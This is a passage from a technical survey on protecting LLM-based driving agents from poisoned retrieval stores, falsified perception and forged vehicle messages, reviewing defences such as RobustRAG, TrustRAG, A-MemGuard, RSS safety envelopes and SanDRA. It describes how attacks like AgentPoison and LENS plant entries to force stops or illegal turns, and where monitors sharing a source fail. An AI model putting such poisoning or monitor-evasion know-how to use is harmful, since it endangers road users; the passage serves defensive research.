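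The service covers England and was still becoming compulsory in late 2026. It entered public testing in 2025 after trials with more than 30 organisations, according to TransportXtra's *Transforming TROs* (2025). The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for a duty to supply the data, but the detailed regulations had not gone before Parliament by 29 September 2026, according to AppyWay's *Everything UK councils need on Digital Traffic Regulation Orders*. AppyWay, which sells software for producing these records, expects councils to have about 12 weeks to put new orders into the digital format once the regulations pass.

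Coverage will therefore be incomplete for some time. The Department for Transport's *Digital Traffic Regulation Orders*, which specifies the data format, says the format can represent a "significant majority" of orders and does not guarantee that it is error-free. A driving agent must not treat a missing record as proof that a street has no restriction. It would also need another source for general duties, such as giving way to pedestrians, because traffic regulation orders deal with particular roads.

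According to the Department for Transport's *Register for the D-TRO Service*, an operator at the department verifies and approves every user. Approved users then manage credentials for the data connection. Publishers start in a separate test environment. The department also specifies checks on the meaning of each record, which the record must pass before it enters central storage. These checks can catch a record that contradicts itself, but they can't distinguish a wrong speed limit from a correct one if the record is well formed.

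These controls make it harder for an outsider to publish a false order, but they do not protect a record after a map supplier has downloaded it and passed it to a car. That protection would require the publisher's signature on the record itself or a direct connection between the car and the service.

The Department for Transport calls the digital record a "digital extract of the legal order". If the record differs from the order, a car that follows the record exactly may still break the law. An operator should link each entry to its legal order so that a reviewer can compare them.

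Unlike paragraphs of text, structured records also let software select every order that applies to a stretch of road by its location, without ranking them by similarity. An attacker therefore could not crowd a speed limit out of the results.

### What vehicle regulations require

Two United Nations regulations govern the security of vehicle data in countries that apply them. The European Union has required both for new vehicle types since July 2022 and for all new vehicles since July 2024. The United States does not use this approval system.

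UN Regulation No. 155 requires vehicle manufacturers to have a cybersecurity management system for finding and reducing risks throughout a vehicle's life. The approval authority assesses this system, which must cover risks from suppliers, testing before sale, and monitoring for attacks afterwards. The regulation's list of threats includes breached back-end servers, messages from untrusted sources, and unauthorised changes to data or code held in the vehicle.

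UN Regulation No. 156, on software updates, requires the manufacturer to identify each software version, protect updates from tampering, and assess whether an update affects any system that the authorities have approved. The vehicle must accept only authentic, intact updates. If an over-the-air update fails or is interrupted, the vehicle must return to the previous version or enter a safe state. That requirement does not cover a false traffic rule that installs successfully, so an operator needs a separate procedure for withdrawing such rules.

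ISO/SAE 21434, an industry standard from 2021, sets out engineering methods that manufacturers can use to meet Regulation 155. It does not prescribe any particular technology. Engineers list what needs protection, work out how an attacker could reach it, rate the harm and feasibility of each attack, and decide how to treat the risk. For a driving agent, this analysis should list the stored text, the embeddings, the encoder and the signing keys as separate items, because an attacker can change the agent's behaviour through any of them.

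These descriptions are based on the 2021 texts, which mention neither language models nor retrieval stores. The UN sometimes amends its regulations, so a manufacturer would need to check the versions in force in late 2026.

It is partly a matter of interpretation whether Regulations 155 and 156 cover a retrieval store. Regulation 155 applies more clearly, because a store in the car is data held in the vehicle and a store in the cloud sits on a back-end server. Regulation 156 defines software as including digital data, and counts a change of configuration parameters as part of an update. On a natural reading, a package of new traffic rules that changes how the car drives is therefore a software update. But an approval authority might treat it as routine content, like a new map, especially if the agent only advises the driver.

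Memories that an agent writes for itself fit the regulation poorly. DiLu's store changes after a drive without any package from the manufacturer, and the change may affect how the car drives next time. If every saved memory counted as an update, the manufacturer would have to assess thousands of them. If none did, the car's behaviour could move away from what the authority approved without anyone having to report it. A manufacturer could avoid the problem by making the store read-only in the car, collecting new experiences centrally, and releasing them in signed batches after review.

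## Checking retrieved text before the model relies on it

A planted entry that gets past review does no harm until the model reads it, so a system can still catch it after retrieval. The defences in this section, nearly all from research on question answering, mostly work on the retrieved entries, unlike the perplexity filter and rephrasing that Chen and colleagues tried against AgentPoison, which work on the query.

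### Separate answers and a vote

An ordinary system puts all the retrieved passages into one prompt, where a single planted passage can change how the model interprets the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, a defence designed to prevent this. It gives the model each passage, or small group of passages, separately, along with the question. If ten passages are given one at a time, the model produces ten answers, and one planted passage can corrupt only one of them.

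RobustRAG then combines the answers. If the possible answers form a short fixed list, it takes a vote. For short free-text answers, it counts how many answers contain each keyword and discards the rare keywords. The model then answers again from the remaining keywords, without seeing any passage. For longer text, RobustRAG combines the answers as the model writes them. At each step, it adds up the probabilities of each possible next word fragment across the separate prompts and picks the fragment with the highest total. If the gap between the two highest totals is too small, it can instead use the fragment the model would have picked with no retrieved text.

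Choosing a manoeuvre from a fixed list is most like the voting case, which also has the simplest guarantee. Suppose the retriever returns k passages and k′ of them are planted. The planted passages have pushed out the k′ lowest-ranked genuine ones, leaving k − k′ genuine votes. If v₁ of these go to the leading answer and v₂ to the runner-up, the attacker cannot change the result as long as

$$v_1-v_2>k'$$

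because k′ planted passages can add at most k′ votes to the runner-up. This holds whatever the planted passages say, even if the attacker knows every detail of the defence. It protects only the answer that the genuine passages support, so if they lead the model to a wrong answer, the vote preserves that too. Xiang and colleagues add a limit that applies to every method of this kind: the useful genuine passages must outnumber the planted ones.

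Llama 2 answered 79% of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly with ordinary retrieval and 78% with RobustRAG, using ten passages from Google Search per question. RobustRAG guaranteed a correct answer to 69% of the questions even if an attacker planted one passage. For free-text answers, the guarantee covered between 26% and 38% of questions across two models and two datasets. It covered none when five of the ten passages were planted.

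### An example with five retrieved entries

Suppose a driving agent nears a crosswalk and retrieves five past experiences. The model reads each one separately and chooses an action based on it alone. The genuine entries, in order of rank, lead it to slow down, keep its speed, slow down, slow down and keep its speed. Each planted entry ranks above all the genuine ones and pushes the lowest-ranked of them off the list.

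| Planted entries | Genuine votes left | Lead | Lead needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 slow, 2 keep speed | 1 | More than 0 | Slow down |
| 1 | 3 slow, 1 keep speed | 2 | More than 1 | Slow down, guaranteed |
| 2 | 2 slow, 1 keep speed | 1 | More than 2 | Attacker can win |
| 3 | 1 slow, 1 keep speed | 0 | More than 3 | Attacker wins |
| 5 | None | None | Not applicable | Attacker decides |

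With two planted entries, the attacker can win by three votes to two by choosing "keep speed", which already has one genuine vote. Two votes for a sudden stop would only tie with "slow down". If the three genuine entries had all agreed, they would have outvoted two planted entries, but three planted entries that agree will win any vote among five. Human drivers often handle similar scenes differently, so entries retrieved from a store of real driving will rarely all agree.

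AgentPoison is designed to produce the case in the last row of the table. Chen and colleagues counted a retrieval as successful only if every returned entry was planted, which happened for about 80% of triggered queries on Agent-Driver. In those cases, the vote includes no genuine entries.

The agent could retrieve more entries so that genuine ones outnumber planted ones. AgentPoison planted 20, so if all of them ranked at the top, the agent would need at least 21 genuine entries that agreed. It would have to retrieve at least 41 entries and read each one separately, and the lowest-ranked might have little in common with the current scene. The attacker could also plant more. In question answering, Zhang and colleagues found that retrieving more texts did little to weaken most attacks on the original Natural Questions dataset.

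Voting is a poor way to apply traffic law. Suppose four retrieved provisions say that drivers may turn right on red after stopping, and a fifth bans the turn at this junction. If the model reads each provision separately and takes a majority vote, it will allow the turn, even though the ban applies. A designer could let a single prohibition override any number of permissions, as DriveReg's decision rule does, but then an attacker could hold the car at the junction by planting one prohibition. Xiang and colleagues tested questions that a single passage can answer and left to future work those that require combining several passages, as many questions of traffic law do.

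### Filtering out near-copies and contradictions

*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the strongest of the seven defences in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. Texts that attackers optimise for the same question and false answer tend to have very similar embeddings, so TrustRAG sorts the retrieved texts into two clusters and removes a cluster whose members are suspiciously alike. A lone planted text can end up in a cluster with genuine ones, so the system also measures how much wording the texts share and keeps a cluster whose wording varies.

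TrustRAG then has the model write down information about the question from its training. The model compares this with the remaining texts, discards those that conflict or are irrelevant, and answers from whichever source it judges more reliable.

This second stage accounted for most of the reduction in false answers when the attacker planted only one text. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several facts, a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model gave PoisonedRAG's false answer 68% of the time with no defence, 54% with clustering alone and 13% with both stages. A driving agent would benefit less, because it retrieves traffic rules where the model's own knowledge is missing or out of date. A model that has learned the American rule allowing turns at a red light might discard accurate text about Singapore's ban because the two conflict.

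Clustering could work better against AgentPoison, whose planted entries share a trigger phrase and so tend to lie close together. But genuine records of the same junction may also lie close together, and the filter could delete the most relevant ones. If every retrieved entry is planted, the filter can at best remove them all. This would do little harm to Agent-Driver, which planned only slightly worse without its experience store, but it would leave an agent that needs a local traffic rule without that rule.

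*SeCon-RAG* (Si, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adds a comparison with documents that people have already verified. A language model extracts the entities each document mentions, how they relate and the document's purpose, and a second prompt scores how closely this structure matches the verified set. SeCon-RAG removes a document only if both this comparison and a clustering test flag it, so it should keep genuine documents that merely resemble each other. The published formula for the clustering test flags documents far from the centre of their cluster, but the paper's explanation describes removing those too close to it, so the inequality is probably reversed. After retrieval, another filter looks for conflicts among the question, the retrieved documents and the model's own knowledge.

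ReliabilityRAG checks whether the retrieved documents contradict each other. According to *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), it tests each pair with a model trained to recognise contradictions, keeps the largest group in which no two documents conflict, and combines their content by keyword. If three documents give a speed limit of 50 km/h and two give 80 km/h, it keeps the three.

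ReliabilityRAG also accounts for the reliability of sources. This helps only if the attacker cannot fake the signs of reliability. For that reason, Xiang and colleagues chose not to rely on search rank or timestamps. The signed source labels described in the previous section would give a car a sounder basis for trusting one document over another.

Like RobustRAG, PRA-RAG (provably robust aggregation, 2026) combines evidence to limit the effect of corrupted passages. It had the lowest error rates of the five published defences in the comparison by Fan and colleagues described below.

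Xu and colleagues point out that methods that combine retrieved texts often assume planted texts are a minority, while filters assume planted texts look unusual or have weak support. The entries AgentPoison plants in Agent-Driver undermine both assumptions. They usually fill the whole list of results, and each one is a genuine record of a driver who was right to stop, apart from the trigger phrase.

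### Checking an agent's memories against each other

*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies a consensus check to agents that learn from stored experience. The model reasons from each retrieved memory separately and reduces the result to a short chain of linked steps. Another prompt summarises the chains as a consensus plan. The model then checks each chain against that plan, and A-MemGuard drops any memory whose chain does not fit.

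The system saves the rejected chain in a separate store of "lessons". Before the agent acts, the system compares the proposed plan with these lessons and has the agent revise the plan if it resembles one. This is meant to stop an agent from saving a bad decision and later copying it, as Agent-Driver did in Xiong and colleagues' experiment.

Wei and colleagues tested A-MemGuard against AgentPoison on two of the three agents in the original AgentPoison study, one that answers general-knowledge questions and one that works with health records. They did not test the third, Agent-Driver. The agents retrieved four memories at a time, using either DPR or REALM as the retriever. Each cell gives the result without A-MemGuard and then with it.

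| Agent, model and retriever | Attack success at retrieval | End-to-end success | Normal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health records, GPT-4o mini, DPR | 100% / 2% | 100% / 36% | 83% / 71% |
| Health records, GPT-4o mini, REALM | 100% / 2% | 100% / 13% | 77% / 75% |
| Health records, Llama 8B, DPR | 100% / 2% | 100% / 36% | 63% / 64% |
| Health records, Llama 8B, REALM | 100% / 0% | 100% / 6% | 49% / 39% |
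| Questions, GPT-4o mini, DPR | 20% / 2% | 36% / 23% | 63% / 77% |
| Questions, GPT-4o mini, REALM | 25% / 6% | 28% / 18% | 71% / 77% |
| Questions, Llama 8B, DPR | 38% / 0% | 48% / 43% | 52% / 66% |
| Questions, Llama 8B, REALM | 32% / 18% | 54% / 34% | 60% / 54% |

A-MemGuard cuts attack success by over 95%, according to the paper's abstract. That matches the retrieval figures for the health-records agent, but end-to-end attack success fell by 64% to 94% on that agent and by only 11% to 36% on the question-answering agent. The change in normal accuracy ranged from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 14.

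The 100% retrieval rate on health records probably measures something different from the rate in Chen and colleagues' study. If all four retrieved memories had been planted, the consensus plan would have been the attacker's. Either Wei and colleagues counted a retrieval as successful when only some of the memories were planted, or the model that wrote the consensus plan relied on its own judgement. The results therefore do not show that A-MemGuard works when every retrieved memory is planted.

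A-MemGuard worked better when the agent retrieved more memories. With Llama and DPR on health records, the attack's end-to-end success rate fell from 42% with two retrieved memories to 4% with eight. A separate test on exam questions used an attack that gets the agent to save bad memories through ordinary-looking requests. With GPT-4o mini, A-MemGuard reduced that attack's success rate from about 67% to 26%.

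The consensus can also fail when there are too few memories or too many planted ones. *MemForm* (2026), which adapts A-MemGuard to another kind of memory, skips the check when there is only one record, because there is nothing to compare it with. Xiong and colleagues' version of Agent-Driver retrieved a single experience for each scene, so it would have had the same problem. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard fails when an attacker floods the store with forged entries that agree with each other. An agent that saves its own decisions could produce such a majority on its own by copying a planted experience and storing each copy as a new memory.

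### True rules that do not apply

Fan and colleagues compared five of these defences on question answering. The table shows the share of attempts in which the model gave the attacker's answer. PoisonedRAG plants a false statement, while LENS, the attack described in the section on traffic rules, plants accurate documents about a rule that does not apply to the question.

| Defence | PoisonedRAG | LENS |
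|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 47.1% |
| RobustRAG | 22.5% | 32.6% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 31.4% | 37.4% |
| SeCon-RAG | 23.6% | 34.4% |
| TrustRAG | 28.2% | 35.9% |
| PRA-RAG | 12.1% | 21.8% |

The five defences removed between 53% and 82% of PoisonedRAG's errors, but only 21% to 54% of those from LENS. The number of planted documents does not seem to explain why LENS is harder to stop. PoisonedRAG planted one document in this test and LENS two or three, and voting works better against a single planted document. But Semantic Chameleon, an attack that plants two documents and does not have to keep to accurate claims, succeeded 47.4% of the time with no defence, almost exactly as often as LENS, and the defences reduced this to between 14.6% and 27.8%.

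In the Android licence example, the planted rule about kernel patches and the genuine evidence about most Android software are both true, so a search for contradictions finds none. Checking the rule against the model's own knowledge or verified documents would tend to confirm it. The two or three LENS documents also serve different purposes, such as stating the rule or linking it to the question's subject, so they need not look like copies of one another.

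Traffic law would cause the same difficulty. A Massachusetts provision that allows a right turn on red does not contradict a Singapore provision that forbids it, if each names its jurisdiction. To reject the Massachusetts rule in Singapore, the agent has to check whether it applies there. Fan and colleagues' applicability audit checks this and reduced LENS to 11.9%, but it left PoisonedRAG at 28.9%, a worse result than four of the five published defences achieved. A driving agent would probably need both kinds of check.

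### Missing driving tests

RobustRAG, TrustRAG, ReliabilityRAG, SeCon-RAG, PRA-RAG and A-MemGuard do not appear to have been tested on a driving agent in published work. Their evaluations cover question answering, web search, written biographies, health records and groups of office-style agents. The closest evidence is indirect. Wei and colleagues' main test used an attack that had already worked on Agent-Driver.

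Queries are also less predictable in driving than in these tests. A driving agent writes a new query for each scene, and an attacker may want to influence all the queries about one kind of junction. Xu and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 attack papers in their survey describe attacks on queries or records not fixed in advance, but only 2 of the 56 defence papers present defences against such attacks. Both protect private data rather than the correctness of answers. Few defences have been tested against attackers who know how they work, although RobustRAG's guarantee holds against such attackers.

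### The cost of delay

Most of these checks need extra calls to a language model while the car is moving, and at 50 km/h the car travels about 14 metres during each second of delay. Braking from that speed at 6 metres per second squared takes about 16 metres, so an extra second before the brakes engage nearly doubles the stopping distance.

Xiang and colleagues timed RobustRAG with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor. The last column shows how far a vehicle moving at 50 km/h travels during the added time.

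| Task and method | Ordinary retrieval | RobustRAG | Extra distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, vote | 0.38 s | 0.62 s | 3 m |
| Short answer, keywords, one example in the prompt | 0.44 s | 1.22 s | 11 m |
| Short answer, keywords, four examples in the prompt | 0.46 s | 1.68 s | 17 m |
| Long text, keywords | 7.69 s | 14.90 s | 100 m |

Reading ten passages separately does not take ten times as long, because each prompt is short and the processor can handle them in parallel. A car's own computer may have less capacity for parallel processing. A vote among fixed actions adds the least time, which is another reason to have the agent choose from a list instead of writing free text.

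A-MemGuard would probably be slower. Even if it processes the memories in parallel, it must write the reasoning chains, then the consensus plan, then the comparisons before the agent starts to plan. If each step took half a second, the car would travel 21 metres before planning began. Wei and colleagues report token use instead of time. On the health-records task, it rose from about 3,600 to 7,800 tokens. They also tried comparing the chains by embedding, which needs less computation, but the attack still succeeded end to end at least 72% of the time.

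Some decisions leave room for these delays. If the agent starts evaluating a turn 100 metres before a junction at 50 km/h, it has about seven seconds, enough for DriveReg's one or two seconds of judgement and several further model calls. Sudden hazards don't leave enough time, so faster software must still handle them. After a long check, the agent must look at the scene again because the traffic light may have changed.

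### Checks that could run before the journey

A check that depends only on the stored entries can run on the operator's server before a new version of the store reaches the car. SeCon-RAG's first filter could partly work this way, since it examines the documents before the search. If each entry took one second, one machine could check Agent-Driver's 23,000 experiences in about six and a half hours.

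The search for contradictions could also move to the server. A store of 1,000 rules has 499,500 possible pairs, but the software could compare only rules with similar embeddings or overlapping locations. An editor could then decide which of two conflicting rules takes priority and record the answer, so that the model doesn't have to work it out on the road. During the same review, the editor could list each rule's conditions, so that a live applicability check would only have to compare them with the scene.

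Software could also check the whole store at once for the pattern that makes AgentPoison's entries dangerous, a phrase that appears in only a few entries and always with the same decision. If, for illustration, one genuine scene in ten ended in a stop, the probability that 20 unrelated scenes would all end in stops by chance would be about 1 in 10²⁰. Some harmless phrases, such as a mention of a red light, would also go with stops, so a person would have to review the results.

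Deshmukh and Das argue in *MemShield* that coordinated attacks also leave traces in metadata, the information about how entries arrived, and that defences miss these traces if they check only the content. Twenty similar experiences uploaded together from one account would deserve a closer look even if the content of each seemed fine.

Some checks depend only on the car's route. Once the navigation system has a route, the agent could retrieve and check the permanent rules for each junction while the car is parked. A route with ten junctions and three possible manoeuvres at each would need 30 queries, or two and a half minutes at five seconds per query. The agent would still need live queries for temporary signs, school buses and detours.

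A-MemGuard's comparison depends on the current scene, so it has to run live to protect the current decision. An agent that records its own experiences could run the comparison again after parking, before it saves anything, when a delay of several seconds is harmless.

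## Checking the chosen action before the vehicle carries it out

Even if a planted entry passes every check on the text, separate software can still block the resulting action. This software uses only the proposed action, sensor data about the road and a set of limits. It doesn't process the stored text, so persuasive wording has no effect on it.

The simplest check is a safety envelope, a set of fixed limits on speed, distance or acceleration that ordinary software enforces independently of the language model.

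### A safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) provides a formula for one such limit. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), working at the driving-technology company Mobileye, set out RSS in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. It is a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care, the legal principle that people should take reasonable care not to harm others. RSS starts from five common-sense rules, the first of which is not to hit someone from behind.

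Suppose the car in front suddenly brakes hard. In the worst case the car behind is still accelerating during its response time, and only then brakes. The smallest safe gap between them is

$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right]_+$$

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, and a is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at b_min or harder, and b_max is the hardest braking assumed for the front car. The plus sign after the bracket means that a negative result is replaced with zero.

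Take two cars at 54 km/h, or 15 metres per second, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared:

$$d_{\min}=7.5+0.25+32-14.1\approx 25.7\text{ metres}$$

If the gap falls below 25.7 metres, the rear car must start braking at at least 4 metres per second squared within half a second. If it is already stationary, it must not move. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always responds this way never hits the car in front, as long as the car in front does not reverse or brake harder than b_max.

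The envelope would stop the car from obeying the false traffic law in the MILD example, which required cars to stay within one second of the vehicle ahead. At 54 km/h, that means a gap of at most 15 metres, and the envelope would make the car brake regardless of which documents were in the store.

The response time ρ has to be short. With ρ = 2 seconds, about what DriveReg needs for one decision, the safe gap grows to 65 metres, so the check belongs in fast conventional software. The other numbers should be kept where changes to the retrieval store can't affect them. An attacker who raised b_min from 4 to 8 would cut the required gap to 9.7 metres, and the car could then follow at 15 metres.

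If we assume that the front car could stop instantly, the gap in the example rises to 39.8 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this means treating every car ahead as stationary, which would prevent traffic from flowing normally. They argue that regulation should set the assumed values.

### What a distance limit misses

An unnecessary stop satisfies the following-distance rule because the rule makes the rear car responsible for the gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered also requiring the front car to speed up when another car approached fast from behind, but they left this out because it could conflict with the duty to brake for the next car ahead. The check would therefore allow AgentPoison's sudden stop on a clear road and the low speeds that resulted from Eslami and Yu's planted remark about minor faults.

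| Corrupted decision | Distance limit or collision prediction | Formal traffic rules |
|---|---|---|
| Follow too closely | Caught | Caught by a safe-distance rule |
| Accelerate into an occupied crosswalk | Caught if the sensors detect the pedestrian | Caught on the same condition |
| Turn right on red at an empty junction in Singapore | Missed | Caught if the check has the local rule and sees the signal |
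| Brake hard on a clear road | Usually missed | Caught by a rule against needless hard braking |
| Slow gently to a stop in a fast lane | Usually missed | Missed unless a rule covers needless slowness |
| Drive into a van that a false report has hidden | Missed if the check uses that report | Missed on the same condition |

The last row is the situation that FuncPoison creates when it corrupts the perception output.

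### Testing an action against the future and the law

*SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) combines collision prediction with formal traffic rules. A language model reads a description of the scene and ranks a few actions, each pairing a speed change with a lane choice. Software translates each action into a logical formula. For example, "stop" becomes the condition that the car eventually reaches a standstill and remains there.

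The software then calculates every position and speed the car could reach while performing the action, and removes those that overlap with the predicted positions of other road users. This is called reachability analysis. If none remain at some moment within the planning period, the action cannot be continued safely and the software rejects it. Otherwise, the path planner must stay within the remaining positions and speeds.

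Three German traffic rules can narrow the options further: keep a safe distance, do not brake abruptly without reason, and obey the speed limit. Lin and colleagues also tried adding these rules to the prompt, which made the model's first suggestion slightly more likely to be safe, but they chose to enforce the rules in the software instead.

In one German city scene, the car approaches a junction at 7.7 metres per second and the user has asked it to go faster. GPT-4o suggests, in order, accelerating into the right lane, moving right at the same speed, and slowing down in the current lane. With the first action, the car would have no safe positions left after 2.4 seconds because of the vehicle ahead. The second also fails. The third avoids a collision but breaks the formalised traffic law, because the car is already too close and too fast to restore a safe distance without braking abruptly.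 The system therefore carries out a separate fail-safe plan and stops the car.

In open-loop tests on 800 recorded urban scenes, at least one of three suggestions was safe in 99.8% of cases, averaged over three driving styles. The check was lenient because it used the other vehicles' recorded paths as its predictions, which made those predictions perfect. Lin and colleagues also left out the traffic rules because many drivers in such recordings break them.

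Nobody attacked the model in these tests, but an attacker could exploit the design to make the vehicle stop. The formal rule against abrupt braking makes an exception for fail-safe actions. Planted text that made all three suggestions unsafe would therefore cause a stop that the rule permits even if it is abrupt. A gentle but needless stop would not break any of the three rules, even without that exception.

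More rules could help with unnecessary stops, such as one requiring the car to move off within a set time after a light turns green. That rule would need exceptions for a pedestrian still on the crosswalk or a blocked junction, so it too would depend on what the car perceives.

### Comparing the scene with earlier evidence

An attacker can target a driving agent's perception. Song, Ozmen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks*, tested four earlier driving agents on simulated scenes from CARLA in which an attacker had falsified the perception results but had not poisoned a retrieval store.

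Each agent faced 46 scenarios in which an attack on object detection mislabelled, removed or invented an object. In another 20, an attack on object tracking, which follows an object from one image to the next, shifted a vehicle or pedestrian into or out of the car's lane. An attack succeeded if it led to a crash or a traffic violation. On average across the four agents, 59.24% of the detection attacks and 72.5% of the tracking attacks succeeded.

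| Agent | Retrieves past experiences | Tracking attacks that succeeded | Detection attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | Yes | 75% | 76% |
| Agent-Driver | Yes | 75% | 72% |
| LLM-Assist | No | 60% | 59% |
| GPT-Driver | No | 80% | 30% |

Song and colleagues found that memories of normal driving misled the two agents that retrieve them. In one scene, the attack turned a stop sign into a 100 km/h speed limit. Agent-Driver kept going at 43 km/h, and its explanation cited similar past scenes in which maintaining speed had been correct. The false sign made these genuine memories look relevant.

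The table only weakly supports blaming memory in general. The two agents with memories did worst on detection attacks, but GPT-Driver did worst on tracking. DiLu also lacked a record of the preceding moments, which would have shown the sign changing. Song and colleagues did not rerun either agent with its memory switched off.

The HUDSON system gives the language model several successive descriptions of the scene and tells it to look for objects that change or vanish between moments, move in ways their speed does not allow, or are out of place, such as a stop sign on a motorway. The model must then take any such inconsistency into account when it chooses an action.

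With GPT-4, HUDSON noticed 83.27% of 3,300 attacks and made a safe decision in 86.36%. Without the added instructions, GPT-4 made a safe decision in only 14.5% of a smaller set of 330. The earlier agents had avoided about 37% of the attacks on them, though in a different set of scenes. The results varied widely with the type of attack:

| What the attacker changed | Inconsistency noticed | Safe decision |
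|---|---|---|
| Stop sign became a speed limit | 100% | 100% |
| Vehicle disappeared | 100% | 100% |
| False pedestrian appeared | 71.67% | 76.67% |
| False stop sign appeared | 90% | 13.33% |
| Vehicle appeared to move out of the way | 48% | 45% |

The false stop sign is the most useful case for judging a defence against unnecessary stops. GPT-4 usually detected that something was wrong but stopped anyway, because stopping seemed cautious. Because the attacker wants the vehicle to stop, detecting the attack is of little use if the response is to stop.

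Each test scored one decision after four clean moments and three falsified ones, so it did not show how the car would have continued. The defence worked less well with fewer clean moments. GPT-4 also took 11.8 seconds on average to respond, during which a car at 50 km/h covers 164 metres. That result is from 2024, and a newer model might be faster. HUDSON's checks are instructions to the same model that chooses the action. If a designer added entries from a retrieval store to the model's prompt, a planted entry could influence both the check and the choice.

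### Checking messages from other vehicles

A car can check a claim about the present scene against what its own cameras show. *SafeCoop* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on cars that send each other descriptions and intentions in ordinary language. Four connected cars using GPT-4.1 mini drove in 32 closed-loop CARLA scenarios and could exchange messages within 200 metres.

The attacks blocked, delayed or altered messages, repeated old ones, or invented vehicles that appeared to confirm a false claim. Three language-model checks then scored each sender. One looked for harmful content, one compared the message with the receiving car's camera images, and one compared it with other cars' messages and the sender's previous ones. The car ignored any sender whose average score was too suspicious.

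Gao and colleagues measured collisions, route completion, time taken and an overall driving score out of 100, for which higher is better.

| Condition | Driving score, no defence | Driving score, with defence |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, cars share messages | 55.94 | Not reported |
| No attack, no messages | 34.72 | Not applicable |
| Blocked messages | 39.60 | Not tested |
| Delayed or repeated messages | 42.30 | 46.26 |
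| False content | 30.31 | 51.27 |
| False content and invented vehicles | 35.13 | 52.62 |

False content made sharing messages worse than driving alone, and the defence restored most of the benefit of sharing. The cars completed 72% of their routes on average without an attack, 43% with false content and 63% with the defence on. False content raised collisions with pedestrians and other vehicles only slightly, but it nearly tripled collisions with fixed parts of the road layout. Unfinished routes probably account for much of the fall in the driving score.

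Delayed or repeated messages were the hardest to identify. The system's F1 score, which combines the share of flagged senders that were compromised with the share of compromised senders that the system flagged, was 33% for these messages and 62% for false content. Delayed or repeated messages may have been accurate when the sender wrote them. A repealed traffic rule causes a similar difficulty because it was once in force.

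F1 against false content with invented vehicles depended heavily on the model, ranging from 7% with GPT-4.1 nano to 75% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The checks took 0.7 to 3.1 seconds, longer than the 20 to 500 milliseconds that Gao and colleagues give as the real-time requirement.

These messages are easier to defend against than entries in a retrieval store because they describe a scene partly visible to the receiving car's sensors, and the car can ignore individual senders. A stored entry may come from a trusted supplier and remain in use for months. This approach is promising against FuncPoison's false reports because camera images can show that a lane reported as clear is blocked. However, images of an empty junction cannot confirm a traffic rule, such as whether Singapore allows a right turn on red.

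### Driving requirements from traffic law

The compliance monitor that Jian and colleagues built could become an independent check of that kind. They divided five Chinese legal documents into 310 provisions and labelled each with the situations it covers, using a tree of 227 labels such as "T-intersection". If K is the set of labels on a provision and Q is the set that describes the current scene, the system retrieves the provision only when

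$$K\subseteq Q$$

A provision passes only if all its conditions are present in the scene. The system returns every provision that passes, so one cannot displace another. A language model then turns the results into lists of what the vehicle must and must not do.

The labels become the weak point. If someone adds the label "rain" to a rule about red lights, the system applies that rule only when it rains, even though the rule's text hasn't changed. Accidental labeling errors have the same effect. When the system assigned labels automatically, it found 95% of the correct ones, but about a quarter of those it assigned were wrong. Its F1 was 0.804, compared with 0.513 for ordinary retrieval.

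Jian and colleagues compared the derived requirements with human-written ones for 896 combinations of scene labels. The overlap in wording, again measured by F1, was 0.733 for duties and 0.772 for prohibitions. These scores are much higher than those of the other methods they tested, but too low for a system that may overrule the driver. A wording score also does not measure how serious an error is, since a requirement with the wrong speed limit can match almost every word.

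The field test is more encouraging. The monitor checked 20 automated driving systems on real roads with virtual traffic, in 15 scenarios designed to provoke violations. It detected illegal crossings of lane markings by 85% of the systems and failures to give way by more than half, and experts confirmed its results. However, the monitor was given the virtual vehicles' positions and did not have to detect them. It reported violations based on the tested vehicles' movements and did not block any action in advance.

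### A separate source as well as a separate model

Jian and colleagues' monitor retrieves law from its own document store. If an operator filled both the monitor's and the agent's stores from the same corrupted download, the monitor would approve an illegal turn for the same reason the agent chose it. MILD's validators have the same weakness. Using a different language model would not remove it, because a competent model that correctly reads a false rule will still reach the false conclusion.

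Suppose the agent makes a wrong decision in a share e of cases. The check misses a share m of ordinary errors, but it misses every error that comes from a source it shares with the agent. If those make up a share s of the total, wrong decisions reach the vehicle in a share

$$e\,[\,s+(1-s)\,m\,]$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the agent chooses a wrong action in 5% of decisions and a fully separate check misses 10% of those errors. Wrong actions then get through in 0.5% of decisions. If half of the errors come from a source that also misleads the check, the figure rises to 2.75%, more than five times as high. Improving the model behind the check lowers the 10% miss rate but doesn't change the share of errors that come from the shared source.

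A check that uses a separate source is still incomplete if it relies on the same model that chose the action. Both copies of the model may misread the same genuine provision, and a tampered model like the one in BALD-RAG could fail both when choosing the action and when checking it. Conventional software can check fixed limits and formal rules without this problem.

The systems that read the road need the same separation. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recommend at least two independent subsystems that can each detect any given object. Two programs that read the same camera image do not fully meet this standard, because a single misleading sign could cause errors in both. SanDRA can take its speed limit from traffic signs, so a false sign might change the limit the check enforces. A map from another supplier, or a laser scanner, would give the attacker another source to defeat.

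### False alarms and unsafe stops

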